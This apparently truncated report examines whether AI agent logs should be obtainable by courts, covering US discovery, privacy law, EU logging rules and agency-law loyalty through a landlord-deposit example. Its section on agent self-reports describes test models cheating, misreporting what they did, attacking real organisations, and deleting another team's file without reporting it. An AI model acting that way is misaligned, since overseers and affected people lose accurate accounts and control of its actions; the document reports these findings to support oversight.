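# Should AI agents keep logs that can be used against their own users?

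## What an agent records and how a court obtains it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as sending messages, buying goods or running code, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers. It works in steps, and the software around the model usually stores the inputs, outputs and actions of each step in an activity log. Engineers, auditors and regulators want such logs for auditability, so that someone entitled to check can reconstruct what happened when an agent pays the wrong person or deletes the wrong file. But the log reveals at least as much about the user, the person or firm that set the task, as about the software. Courts, police and opponents in a lawsuit can obtain it in several ways, either from the user or from the provider, the company that runs the agent and usually holds its records.

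A record kept to check on an agent can therefore become evidence against its user. The law has partial answers to the same problem with human helpers. Someone who acts for another person owes them loyalty, a duty to put that person's interests first within the task. Privilege keeps certain conversations, chiefly those with lawyers, out of evidence even when they are relevant. Courts and legislatures developed both rules for people, and how far either applies to software is unsettled. Most of the rulings so far are American, so this section starts with US federal procedure.

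### What the log holds and where it sits

The log begins with the user's typed or spoken instruction. It then records the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working out what to do. Several providers show users only a summary of this trace. The log also includes tool calls, which are single requests to outside software (a search, a payment, a file deletion), and their results. Approvals show when the user clicked yes, or which setting let the agent go ahead without asking. Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen also take screenshots, which capture whatever else is open on the screen.

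These parts may be stored on different machines. The location depends on the agent's design, according to an August 2026 article by HaystackID, a company that collects evidence for litigants. An agent that runs in the cloud may leave nearly everything on the provider's servers, under the provider's deletion schedule. An agent built into a browser splits the record between the user's device and the provider's servers. Perplexity, for example, has said that login credentials for its Comet browser stay on the user's device, while the browser's assistant relays information from the screen to the company's servers. Outside services such as banks, shops and email hosts also log what the agent did there, and those entries survive even if the user and the provider delete their own records.

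In a hypothetical case, a landlord tells an AI agent running in the cloud to "find grounds to keep the deposit". The agent searches her email and finds a quote for floor repairs from before the tenancy. It sends the tenant a claim that treats the quote as the cost of damage he caused. He sues to get his deposit back. The provider's servers now hold five log entries.

| Entry | What it contains | Where else it exists |
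|---|---|---|
| 1. Instruction | "Find grounds to keep the deposit", with the date and time | Only in the landlord's memory |
| 2. Email search | The search terms and the messages returned, including the old quote | The messages are in her mailbox; the search may be in the email host's logs |
| 3. Reasoning trace | The passage in which the model settles on the quote as the basis for a deduction | Nowhere |
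| 4. Approval | A setting that lets the agent send email without asking her first | Her account settings |
| 5. Message sent | The text of the claim | Her sent folder and the tenant's inbox |

At first, the tenant has only the fifth entry. He wants the first as well, because in many US states the penalty depends on the landlord's state of mind. In California, a landlord who keeps a deposit in bad faith can owe up to twice its amount on top of the tenant's actual losses. Before agents, her wish to find a pretext might have stayed in her head, or in a conversation that an assistant half remembered, but now the log records it with a timestamp.

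Most deposit disputes go to state small-claims courts, which allow little or no formal exchange of documents. The example assumes a dispute large enough for an ordinary civil court. Many states model their rules for such courts on the federal ones.

### Asking the landlord

The tenant can first seek the logs through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant material. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, he can request documents and electronic data, and the landlord must produce whatever is in her "possession, custody, or control". The material must be relevant, not privileged, and proportionate to the case. Agent logs are not exempt just because the technology is new. The law firm K&L Gates, in *Litigation Minute* (2026), advises companies to treat prompts, outputs and activity logs like any other electronic evidence.

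The landlord does not possess the provider's servers, so the request turns on "control", a word the rules leave undefined. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Rule 34 and Rule 45 "Possession, Custody, or Control"* (2024), the work of a research institute of judges and litigators, sorts the case law into three tests:

- **Legal right.** A party controls what she has a legal right to obtain on demand. Some courts in eight of the federal circuits use this test, including the Ninth, which covers California.
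- **Legal right plus notification.** The party must also tell her opponent about relevant material that she knows a third party holds, even if she has no right to it.
- **Practical ability.** A party controls whatever she is able to get in practice, with or without a right to it. Some courts in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, use this test.

Courts don't divide neatly by circuit, and those within the Tenth Circuit have applied all three tests. The Sedona Conference wants judges to abandon the practical-ability test, arguing that courts using it have held parties responsible for data they could not get.

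The choice of test hardly matters for the landlord's instruction. If she can open the app and export her history, she has a right to it and must produce it whichever test applies. The reasoning trace is a harder case if the provider shows her only a two-line summary and keeps the full text. Under the legal-right test, whether she must produce the trace depends on her contract and perhaps on privacy law. A statute that lets people demand their own data from companies could arguably expand what she has a "legal right to obtain", and so what the tenant can get through her. Under the practical-ability test, a judge might ask whether the provider would send her the trace if she asked its support desk. Under the notification test, she would at least have to tell the tenant that the trace exists.

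### Asking the provider

If the landlord's export is incomplete, the tenant can turn to the provider. Rule 45 lets a litigant serve a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, on someone outside the case. That would often be enough to obtain a paper file from a warehouse, but the Stored Communications Act, a federal statute of 1986, may prevent the provider from handing over stored messages.

The Act (U.S. Code, 2010) forbids two kinds of company from knowingly disclosing the contents of communications to anyone: providers of an "electronic communication service", such as an email host, and providers of a "remote computing service", which stores or processes data for customers. The ban applies only to services offered to the public, so it does not apply to a firm that runs an agent on its own servers for its own staff. "Contents" covers any information about the substance or meaning of a communication.

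The Act's exceptions let a provider disclose contents to the addressee of a message, with the consent of the sender, an addressee or (for remote computing) the subscriber, where providing the service requires it, in certain reports to the authorities, and in response to a valid government demand. There is no exception for civil discovery. However, a provider may give any private party records that contain no contents. Session times are clearly records of this kind. A tool call that includes the words of an email search probably counts as contents, and an agent's log mixes the two throughout.

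It is unclear how much of this applies to agents, since Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision directly addressing whether a conversation with a chatbot is a protected communication. If the Act applies, the provider will refuse the tenant's subpoena.

After that refusal, the tenant has to go back to the landlord, and the Act does little to protect her from his request. Colorado Lawyer describes two relevant rulings. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a federal court in Michigan considered text messages held by the city's pager company. The court accepted that the company could not answer a civil subpoena, but it found that the city controlled the messages because it could ask for them, and ordered the city to authorise their release. In *Al Noaimi v. Zaid* (2012), a federal court in Kansas ordered a litigant to consent to disclosure by his email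 provider. The Act allows disclosure with consent, and a judge can order a party to give it. So in a civil case, the Act's main effect is that the tenant must seek the records through the landlord instead of directly from the provider. It protects her most when she can neither export the material nor release it by consenting.

### Police and the third-party doctrine

Now suppose that a prosecutor suspects the landlord of defrauding a whole building of tenants. The Stored Communications Act lets the government obtain records in ways that the tenant can't, with different requirements for different records. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022), the government needs a warrant for contents that a communication service has held for 180 days or less, and a warrant requires probable cause, meaning good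 reason to expect evidence of a crime. For older contents, and for those that a remote computing service holds, the government can use a subpoena or court order, which requires less justification, if the customer receives notice. It can also use a subpoena to get basic account details such as name, session times and means of payment.

The 180-day line made some sense when servers deleted mail quickly. Whether the Constitution now overrides it depends on the third-party doctrine. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, but the Supreme Court held in 1976 that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his bank's records because he had given the bank the information voluntarily. On this view, anyone who gives a company information takes the risk that the company will pass it on. A broad reading of the doctrine would leave almost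 everything an agent's provider holds without constitutional protection.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that investigators conducted a search, and needed a warrant, when they obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records from his carriers. They had used a court order that required less than probable cause. The Court reasoned mainly that the records gave an intimate view of a person's life and that the suspect had not shared them in any ordinary sense, because a phone logs its location simply by operating and modern life is hardly possible without one.

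The U.S. Supreme Court went further in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police looking for a bank robber had obtained about two hours of a man's movements from Google's Location History, a feature that users switch on. The government argued that he had volunteered the data, but the Court held, six to three, that taking it was a search. It compared location history to the emails, documents, photographs and calendars that a user keeps on Google's servers and reasonably regards as his own. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, notes that this comparison was not part of the holding but suggests that the warrant requirement may reach other cloud data. Justice Alito, dissenting, stressed that Location History is optional and would have applied the third-party doctrine.

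This reasoning only partly fits an agent's log. The log is at least as revealing as a calendar, and may contain the user's calendar. But the majority also relied on the user not having "truly shared" his location, in the sense of wanting a third party to see or use it. The landlord did want the provider's system to use her email to complete the task, and a prosecutor could cite that difference to argue against protecting the log. The better answer is probably that she wanted a machine to process her documents without anyone at the company reading them, which is also how people use cloud email. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), which surveyed the cases in May, just before *Chatrie*, found no federal decision on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in chatbot histories.

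A warrant requirement slows investigators down and makes them give reasons to a judge, but they can still obtain the log. They can also use a prompt to identify a person. In September 2025, federal investigators knew a suspect only by an online username, according to the Congressional Research Service. He had told an undercover agent that he had once asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The investigators obtained a warrant that required OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to identify the account behind that prompt.

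Police can sometimes get logs from the user's phone instead of the provider. In a vandalism case that the Congressional Research Service also describes, officers seized a suspect's phone and, by their account, he gave them the passcode and agreed to a search. They found conversations in which he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. When a user validly consents to a search, officers can read logs that open on the phone without a warrant or the provider's cooperation.

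The published numbers of government demands for user data are small but growing. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 demands for content in the second half of 2025, of which 62 led to disclosure. In the first half of 2026, the company received 146, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, and demands for non-content records rose from 224 to 620. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported two content demands and 20 non-content demands for the second half of 2025. These figures exclude civil discovery from users, which does not go through the provider.

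### The duty not to destroy

The landlord is generally allowed to delete a damaging log before any dispute is in sight. Once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, she must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records. That duty might begin when the tenant writes back that he will see her in court. A judge could decide it began earlier, when the claim went out, if she already expected a dispute.

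Rule 37(e) governs what happens when a party loses electronic records. It adopts a preservation duty that courts had already developed, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains. A judge must find that the party should have kept the information, that she lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and that it cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss also harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. The judge may impose the heaviest sanctions only after finding that the party acted "with the intent to deprive another party of the ...". These sanctions are presuming that the lost log was unfavourable to her, telling the jury that it may or must presume so, and deciding the whole case against her. The official committee note, reproduced on EDRM's *Rule 37* page, explains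 that even gross negligence does not justify these sanctions, because carelessly lost data might have favoured either side.

If the provider's automatic deletion schedule erased the log before the dispute arose, Rule 37(e) does not apply. If it erased the log afterwards, the judge will ask whether the landlord could have exported the log or turned deletion off. Under the committee note, judges should make allowance for individuals who know little about litigation. The duty to preserve records does not generally require anyone to start creating them.

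As HaystackID points out, the landlord's duty to preserve the log does not suspend the provider's deletion schedule, and a letter from the tenant asking the provider to keep the log does not by itself bind a company outside the case. The tenant generally needs a subpoena or a court order, and by then the entries may be gone. The government can act faster because the Stored Communications Act lets it require a provider to preserve an account's records while it applies for a warrant or other order. Anthropic received seven such preservation requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. A prosecutor may therefore be able to obtain a log that the provider would have deleted before a tenant could get it.

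### England and continental Europe

American discovery is unusually broad, and England comes closest to it. On standard disclosure, an English party must search for and list the documents that she relies on, and also those that harm her own case or help her opponent's. A document is in her control if she has a right to inspect or copy it, so a log that the landlord can download would count. An English court can also order an outsider such as the provider to disclose documents, if they are likely to matter and disclosure is necessary to deal with the claim fairly or to save costs. Continental systems have no such general duty. A German court may order a party or a third party to produce a document that one side has referred to, but the tenant would have to identify it with some precision, which is difficult for a log he has never seen. French judges also order particular documents on request.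 European data protection law separately entitles people to a copy of the personal data that others hold about them. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a dispute over a patient's dental records, that someone may use this right even to prepare a lawsuit. The tenant appears by name in the landlord's log, so he could try it, subject to limits that protect the rights of others.

### Records and reports

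All these routes begin with an outsider who already has a suspicion or grievance, and the landlord or the provider can usually object before a judge. Reporting, by contrast, can begin with the provider, which may notice something in a user's activity and go to the authorities unasked. An agent with access to email could in principle do the same. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they become aware of. The Stored Communications Act also allows them to disclose the contents of communications when they believe in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury, and to give police material that they came across inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime.

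Providers send far more reports about users than they receive government requests. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases and received 794 government requests of all kinds. A ban on long-term logs would do little to stop these reports, since a provider can scan a conversation as it happens and keep nothing beyond what it reports. A provider can also store complete logs without ever volunteering anything from them. Whether an agent should inform on its user is therefore a separate question from whether it should keep a record that a court might order someone to produce, and this report covers only the second.

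### Four separate choices

That narrower question has four parts, which people who argue about "logging" often treat as one. The first is whether to record anything and, if so, which entries. The landlord's provider could keep the message the agent sent and discard the reasoning trace. A subpoena can't obtain an entry that never existed, though the tenant's lawyer can still ask the landlord under oath what she told the agent to do.

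The user's exposure also depends on the retention period, the time the provider keeps the record before routine deletion. Most disputes take a while to surface, so a record kept for three years is much more likely to be available to a court than one deleted after thirty days.

Who can read the log also depends on who holds the encryption key. If the provider encrypts the log so that only the landlord can open it, a warrant served on the provider yields unreadable data. Rule 34 still applies to the landlord, since she can open the log and a judge can order her to.

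Finally, the law determines how logs may be used. A legislature could let safety investigators read agent logs but bar the same logs from a dispute over a deposit, or admit them only for certain claims. Neither an engineering decision nor a promise in the provider's terms of service can set such limits, because a private contract does not bind a court.

The main positions in the debate combine these choices differently. One is to keep full logs and let courts obtain them like any other document. The opposite is for the agent to build no file on its user. Two intermediate positions are to keep the logs but restrict their legal use, or to encrypt them with a key that only the user holds. Auditability requires somebody to record the agent's actions and keep the record for a time, which rules out the strictest versions of the no-file position. It doesn't settle who can read the landlord's instruction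 or whether the tenant may put it before a judge.

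## The case for full logs that courts can use

People who favour full logs would let the tenant have the landlord's instruction. On their view, an agent's log is a record like an email or an invoice, and a court should be able to obtain it on the same terms. The argument has four premises:

1. Agents act in chains that nobody can reconstruct without a record.
2. An agent's own account of what it did is unreliable.
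3. People whom an agent harms need proof of what happened.
4. A record that courts can't reach protects wrongdoers.

Long chains and unreliable agents are reasons to keep a log, but only the claims about proof and wrongdoers are reasons to let a court use it. People dispute those claims more.

### Long chains of action

Someone who uses an ordinary chatbot still sends the email or makes the payment herself, and can usually remember doing it. An agent may take dozens of steps while she is asleep. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early statement of the case for logs, points out that an agent can take several consequential actions in quick succession before any human notices. It can also start other agents to do parts of the job, and each of those agents can malfunction in its own way.

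Some harm takes years to surface. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company using an agent to find, interview and hire staff. If the agent is biased, the bias shows only across many decisions. An investigator would need old records, including those of agents that no longer run, because a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory and carry on. Chan and colleagues conclude that logs may have to be kept for a significant time after the agent stops running.

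Economists have long studied this situation as the principal-agent problem, in which someone who delegates a task knows less about how it was done than whoever did it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies that theory to AI and calls for more visibility into agents and for liability when they cause harm. But Kolt doubts that ordinary monitoring will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. This is a fair worry about logs, which are useful as a check only if someone reads them. It is also one of the better arguments for court access, because a regulator with millions of logs will read very few of them, whereas the tenant has every reason to read five entries closely.

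### Why not ask the agent?

Having the agent report what it did would be simpler than keeping full logs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined how well that works in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models had to hack into a simulated computer environment and find a hidden string of characters. AISI counted it as cheating when a model broke a task's rules or went outside its defined scope. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic across 475 runs each, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats such rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

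When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model reported the action but said it was permitted, which may have been a misunderstanding. The reasoning traces were also unreliable. Models often cheated without writing anything about it, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely produced a trace for the action in question. In other runs, a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI detected the cheating by having the monitor and human reviewers review the full sequence of reasoning and actions.

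These results strongly support recording tool calls. Their support for keeping reasoning traces is weaker, because the traces often left out what an overseer would look for. A judge in the deposit case should likewise bear in mind that the passage in which the model settles on the old repair quote may not fully explain why the agent used it.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. It also describes an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted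 a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

These figures come from test scenarios and don't measure how often an agent cheats in everyday tasks such as booking a flight. Even the best agents need watching, despite their low rates. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent cheats in about eight runs out of a thousand, and since nobody knows in advance which eight, finding them afterwards requires a record of all thousand.

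### Proof for the people harmed

Neither the team that lost its file nor the tenant had given the agent a task. Outsiders like these can see the result of an agent's work but not the conversation that led to it.

Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" in another set of AISI tests. The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking, which the public can't do. AISI discovered the problem on 28 July 2026, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A victim of such an attack would struggle to trace it to an AI agent without records from whoever ran the agent.

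Evidence from everyday use is plentiful but weak. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. An AI classifier rated 618 of them as significant, meaning that recovery was a real burden, and 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The site describes these as reports, not verified events. They come largely from places popular with programmers, such as GitHub and Hacker News, so they are probably poor evidence about landlords and tenants. They do show why people want records, because without a log, a stranger has only the poster's word that an agent wiped a folder.

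The tenant needs a log mainly to establish who was at fault. The claim he received has at least two possible explanations: the landlord told her agent to find a pretext, or she asked for a fair calculation and the agent misread the date on the quote. She may owe a penalty for bad faith in the first case, while in the second she might owe only the deposit and have a complaint of her own against the provider. Chan and colleagues argue that logs can "tie behaviour to specific user choices", and here the logged instruction alone would do so. Without it, she can blame the software in either case, and he has little evidence to contradict her.

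### Closed records and wrongdoers

If the law let safety investigators read agent logs but kept the logs out of court, a landlord who wanted a pretext to use against a tenant would be better off instructing an agent than a human assistant. If she emailed the assistant, the tenant could obtain the email in discovery, and his lawyer could question the assistant under oath. If she had an agent do the same work, the tenant could not use its logs in court. Supporters of full logs think the law should not reward people for giving an instruction to an agent instead of a person. The law professor Ira Robbins has likewise argued against creating a special privilege for conversations with AI.

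The argument is most persuasive when people deliberately delegate wrongdoing, as when a fraudster has an agent write to hundreds of victims. Chan and colleagues expect agents to make such schemes easier for people without much skill, and argue that enforcers will need ways to identify the users behind them.

The comparison with a human assistant fits the landlord less well, because she might otherwise have done the search herself and told nobody why. The log then gives the tenant evidence he would not have had before agents existed. A supporter of full logs could reply that email did the same when it replaced telephone calls, and that courts did not exempt email just because people wrote it carelessly. An email does have a human recipient who may repeat it, whereas many people think of an instruction to software as closer to a private note. But private notes are not exempt from discovery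 either, so existing law favours the supporters here, whatever users expect.

### What the proposals ask for

Chan and colleagues suggest that the company running an agent should log certain inputs and outputs, and that outside services such as booking sites should log what the agent does there. The level of detail would rise with the risk. A summary might be enough for an everyday agent, while a regulator might require a complete record of one in a high-risk setting. They also discuss monitoring that needs no stored log. They present these as options that need more research and don't call for immediate adoption.

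By 2026 detailed logging had wide support. After a meeting on AI safety in Singapore that May, researchers, AI companies and government institutes agreed on ten principles for managing agents, including auditability. Under this principle, developers of agents should build software that captures inputs, tool calls and their settings, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The traces should include plans the agent rejected and the influence of any information it looked up. Developers should also give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers, the organisations that put an agent to work, should adapt the logging to their setting, protect the logs, make tampering detectable and use alerts so that the records help them respond to incidents. When several agents work together, whoever coordinates them has to keep their records consistent.

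Such a log would reveal more than the five entries in the deposit case. A record of rejected plans might show, for instance, that the agent first reported no damage beyond ordinary wear, and that it used the old quote only after the landlord told it to look again. The Singapore principle would let "authorised parties" reconstruct an agent's actions, but it doesn't settle whether an opponent in a lawsuit is one of them.

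### What EU law requires

The Singapore principles are not binding. The EU's AI Act requires logging, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor it after sale, or help deployers monitor it in use. The Article does not specifically mention prompts or tool calls. It gives more detail only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, whose logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

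Article 19 of the Act requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6), which the European Commission's *Article 26* page reproduces, sets the same minimum for the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system in its professional work. Each has to keep only the logs under its own control. Other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can override the six-month minimum.

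A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a regulated product, such as a machine or medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Or it may serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. General shopping, email and negotiation are not on the list. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a system intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience does not perform a safety function.

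These duties therefore generally do not apply to an ordinary consumer agent or to the agent that wrote to the tenant, but they would probably apply to an agent that a company uses to rank job applicants. Both kinds of agent could run on the same model, because the classification depends mostly on the intended use.

Even for high-risk systems, the duties don't apply yet. The amendments postponed the rules for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The rules for AI in regulated products follow in 2028. The EU said it made the changes partly because technical standards were late.

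Two of the unfinished standards concern logging. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, sets out common requirements for recording events in AI systems and a model for organising the information. It had reached its final draft by June 2026. That month, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. According to the German engineering association VDE, the European draft covers, among other things, how to use risk management to choose which events to log and which events deployers need for monitoring. Both standards apply to AI systems in general, not specifically to agents.

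All of this European work is about overseers. Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't give private litigants a right to a log, so a tenant in Germany or France would still depend on the narrower ways of obtaining one available there.

### From overseer to opponent

An overseer can't judge whether the deposit agent did what the landlord asked without reading the landlord's instruction. The tenant needs the same log entry, because the instruction is also the tenant's best evidence of bad faith. So the provider can't solve the problem by recording the agent's actions and leaving out the user's words.

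But an investigator can read the instruction without passing it to the tenant. The evidence that agents misreport their own actions shows that someone needs access to the log, but not that everyone suing the user should have it. If the tenant has a claim to the log, that claim is based on his own loss and on how courts treat other documents.

The two purposes differ more when logs are kept for a long time. Researchers who look for slow harms such as biased hiring can often work with totals, or with records that no longer identify anyone, and Chan and colleagues suggest limiting access in these ways. But if the provider keeps the identifiable log for years in the meantime, it could be brought into the landlord's divorce or a dispute with a business partner. Chan and colleagues warn that once agents take over much of what people do, information about an agent may amount to information about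 its user. For investigations of particular users, they suggest requiring a "compelling need", an independent adjudicator's approval, or both before identifiable records are released. American courts require less than a compelling need for civil discovery.

Supporters of full logs reply that courts already limit litigants to material that is relevant and proportionate to the case. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, judges assess proportionality by weighing the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information and resources, how much the material would help to resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. A judge can also issue a protective order that limits who may see a document or how they may use it. In a dispute over a deposit, a judge would be unlikely to order the landlord to hand over three years of logs.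 The tenant might get the entries about his flat from the weeks around the claim, but nothing about the landlord's health or other tenants.

A judge can keep the landlord's unrelated conversations out of the case while admitting the one instruction that harmed the tenant. This is a good answer to the fear of fishing expeditions, and it makes a total ban on court use hard to justify. The case for access is strong when the user's instruction is part of the wrong and the person asking for it is the one who was harmed.

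The filter does much less for someone who believes users should be able to speak candidly to an agent that works for them. The more clearly a sentence like "find grounds to keep the deposit" reveals a landlord's motive, the more relevant it is, so the filter doesn't protect it. The filter also depends on somebody using it. A landlord with a lawyer will object to a broad request and offer a narrow set of entries, but one without a lawyer may export her whole history and send it because she doesn't know she can refuse.

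## The case that an agent should not build a file on its user

A judge can keep most of the landlord's history from the tenant, but only after the provider has collected it. People who put loyalty first object to the collection itself. They argue that an agent that reads someone's email and hears her half-formed plans works for her, and that a good helper does not compile a dossier her opponents can use. She gives the agent so much access only because she expects it to act in her interest. If she comes to think its records could be used against her, she may tell it less than it needs to know.

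This view takes its main idea from the law of human agents. That law protects the principal, the person for whom an agent acts, but it also requires agents to keep records, so it only partly supports the case against keeping a file.

### What a human agent owes

American courts developed these duties case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised them in its Restatement (Third) of Agency, which courts often follow although it is not a statute. The official text defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control (*Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006).

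Section 8.01 requires the agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Section 8.05 forbids the agent to use or communicate the principal's confidential information "for the agent's own purposes or those of a third party". Section 8.12 concerns records, and DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* describes it as a duty to keep accounts of money and other property that the agent receives or pays out for the principal, and to present them to her.

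A human agent has to keep records, but owes them to the principal. A property manager who collects rent must be able to show the landlord where the money went. Nothing in section 8.12 entitles a tenant to see those accounts. The section also covers only money and property, which is less than an activity log covers. The manager must record the deposit, but need not write down why the landlord wants to keep it. Agents also have a separate duty to tell the principal about facts that matter to their work, but a manager can do that by phone.

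The duty of confidentiality is broader and lasts longer. According to DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, it continues after the relationship ends and binds subagents, the people an agent brings in to help. In a 2015 case, a federal court in New York held that the duty could bind an investment bank that had never signed a confidentiality agreement. English law is at least as strict. According to *Chapter 13 Outline answers to essay questions*, an Oxford University Press study aid for law students, an English agent must do more than take reasonable precautions with the principal's information, and the duties of confidentiality and accounting both continue after the agency ends.

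Under section 8.06, a principal can waive her protection only if the agent deals fairly with her and discloses the facts that would reasonably affect her decision. Her consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

### Applying loyalty to software

None of this binds the landlord's software directly. Kleinberger (2011) points out in a textbook on agency law that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even when it acts as a go-between. It can't agree to serve anyone, and a court can't make it pay damages. Scholars who apply the law of agency to AI therefore mostly use it as a model for how companies should build agents, or for new rules that would bind the companies.

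Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a user who asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 but pays $450 to another seller, because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user stays within budget and never learns of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but Riedl and Desai argue that those aims don't clearly rule out such a purchase. They would add loyalty to the principal as a training goal, except where an action would break the law.

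Conflict with the user can be part of an agent's design. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranked the platform's instructions above developers' and developers' above users'. Riedl and Desai warn that, under this ranking, a company that deploys an agent could give it secret instructions that conflict with the user's.

Kolt comes closer to the question of logs. He discusses a duty of confidentiality that would stop AI agents from disclosing information against a user's interests, and a duty to tell users about conflicts of interest. He also adapts an idea from the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, that an agent should be presumed disloyal unless it can explain how its actions served the user. Their paper *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021) argues more generally that companies should have to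 act in the best interests of the people who expose their data to them.

Opportunism here means a company exploiting its access for its own gain, for example by steering a purchase or reusing private messages in advertising. A court order is a different threat, since the provider gains nothing by obeying it. The scholarship on loyalty therefore gives good reasons to question why a provider keeps a file, but weaker reasons to resist a judge's order to hand it over.

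None of these scholars concludes that agents should keep no logs. Kolt supports logging and sees developers' ability to make AI agents record their activities automatically as an advantage. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, still want agents trained to be loyal, but say that companies "will need to keep logs in case of litigation". They also warn against treating software as a legal agent, because companies could then blame the software. Air Canada tried this when its chatbot misinformed a customer about fares, arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

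### Files that serve the provider

The loyalty view is strongest against records that providers keep for their own purposes. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed several AI companies' policies in autumn 2025. Anthropic had just extended its retention period for consumer conversations from 30 days to five years, unless users opted out of training on their data. If a user rated an answer thumbs up or thumbs down, the company could keep the conversation for up to ten years. Google kept activity in its Gemini apps for 18 months by default. Mireshghallah and Li list legal proceedings among the ways outsiders can see full transcripts.

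A human agent who kept a client's confidential papers to improve his own business would need her consent. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, he would have to tell her the facts that mattered to her decision, surely including that he would keep a copy for ten years and that a court could obtain it. A click on a thumbs-up button is poor evidence that a user understood this. If providers had to meet the Restatement's standard, many users would probably refuse. The tenant's lawyer would then find less on the server because the provider had no good reason to keep it, not because anyone had hidden evidence from him.

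European law reaches a similar result without relying on agency law. Under Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may process only the personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for its purpose, a principle called data minimisation. It also may not keep the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. The United States has no general federal equivalent, but some states, including California, have comparable rules.

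Data minimisation allows some logs, because necessity depends on the purpose. A provider that investigates malfunctions can justify keeping tool calls for a time, but it would struggle to justify keeping the landlord's instruction for five years in case it proves useful. The GDPR also limits the right to erasure where someone needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim, so even a strict reading would not let the landlord avoid a lawsuit by having the records erased.

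Mireshghallah and Li recommend doing some minimisation on the user's own device, before the provider receives anything. Software on the landlord's laptop could search her mailbox and send the provider only the repair quotes and the tenancy dates. The provider could not then disclose the rest of her mail, because it would never have received it.

### Is the agent part of the user's mind?

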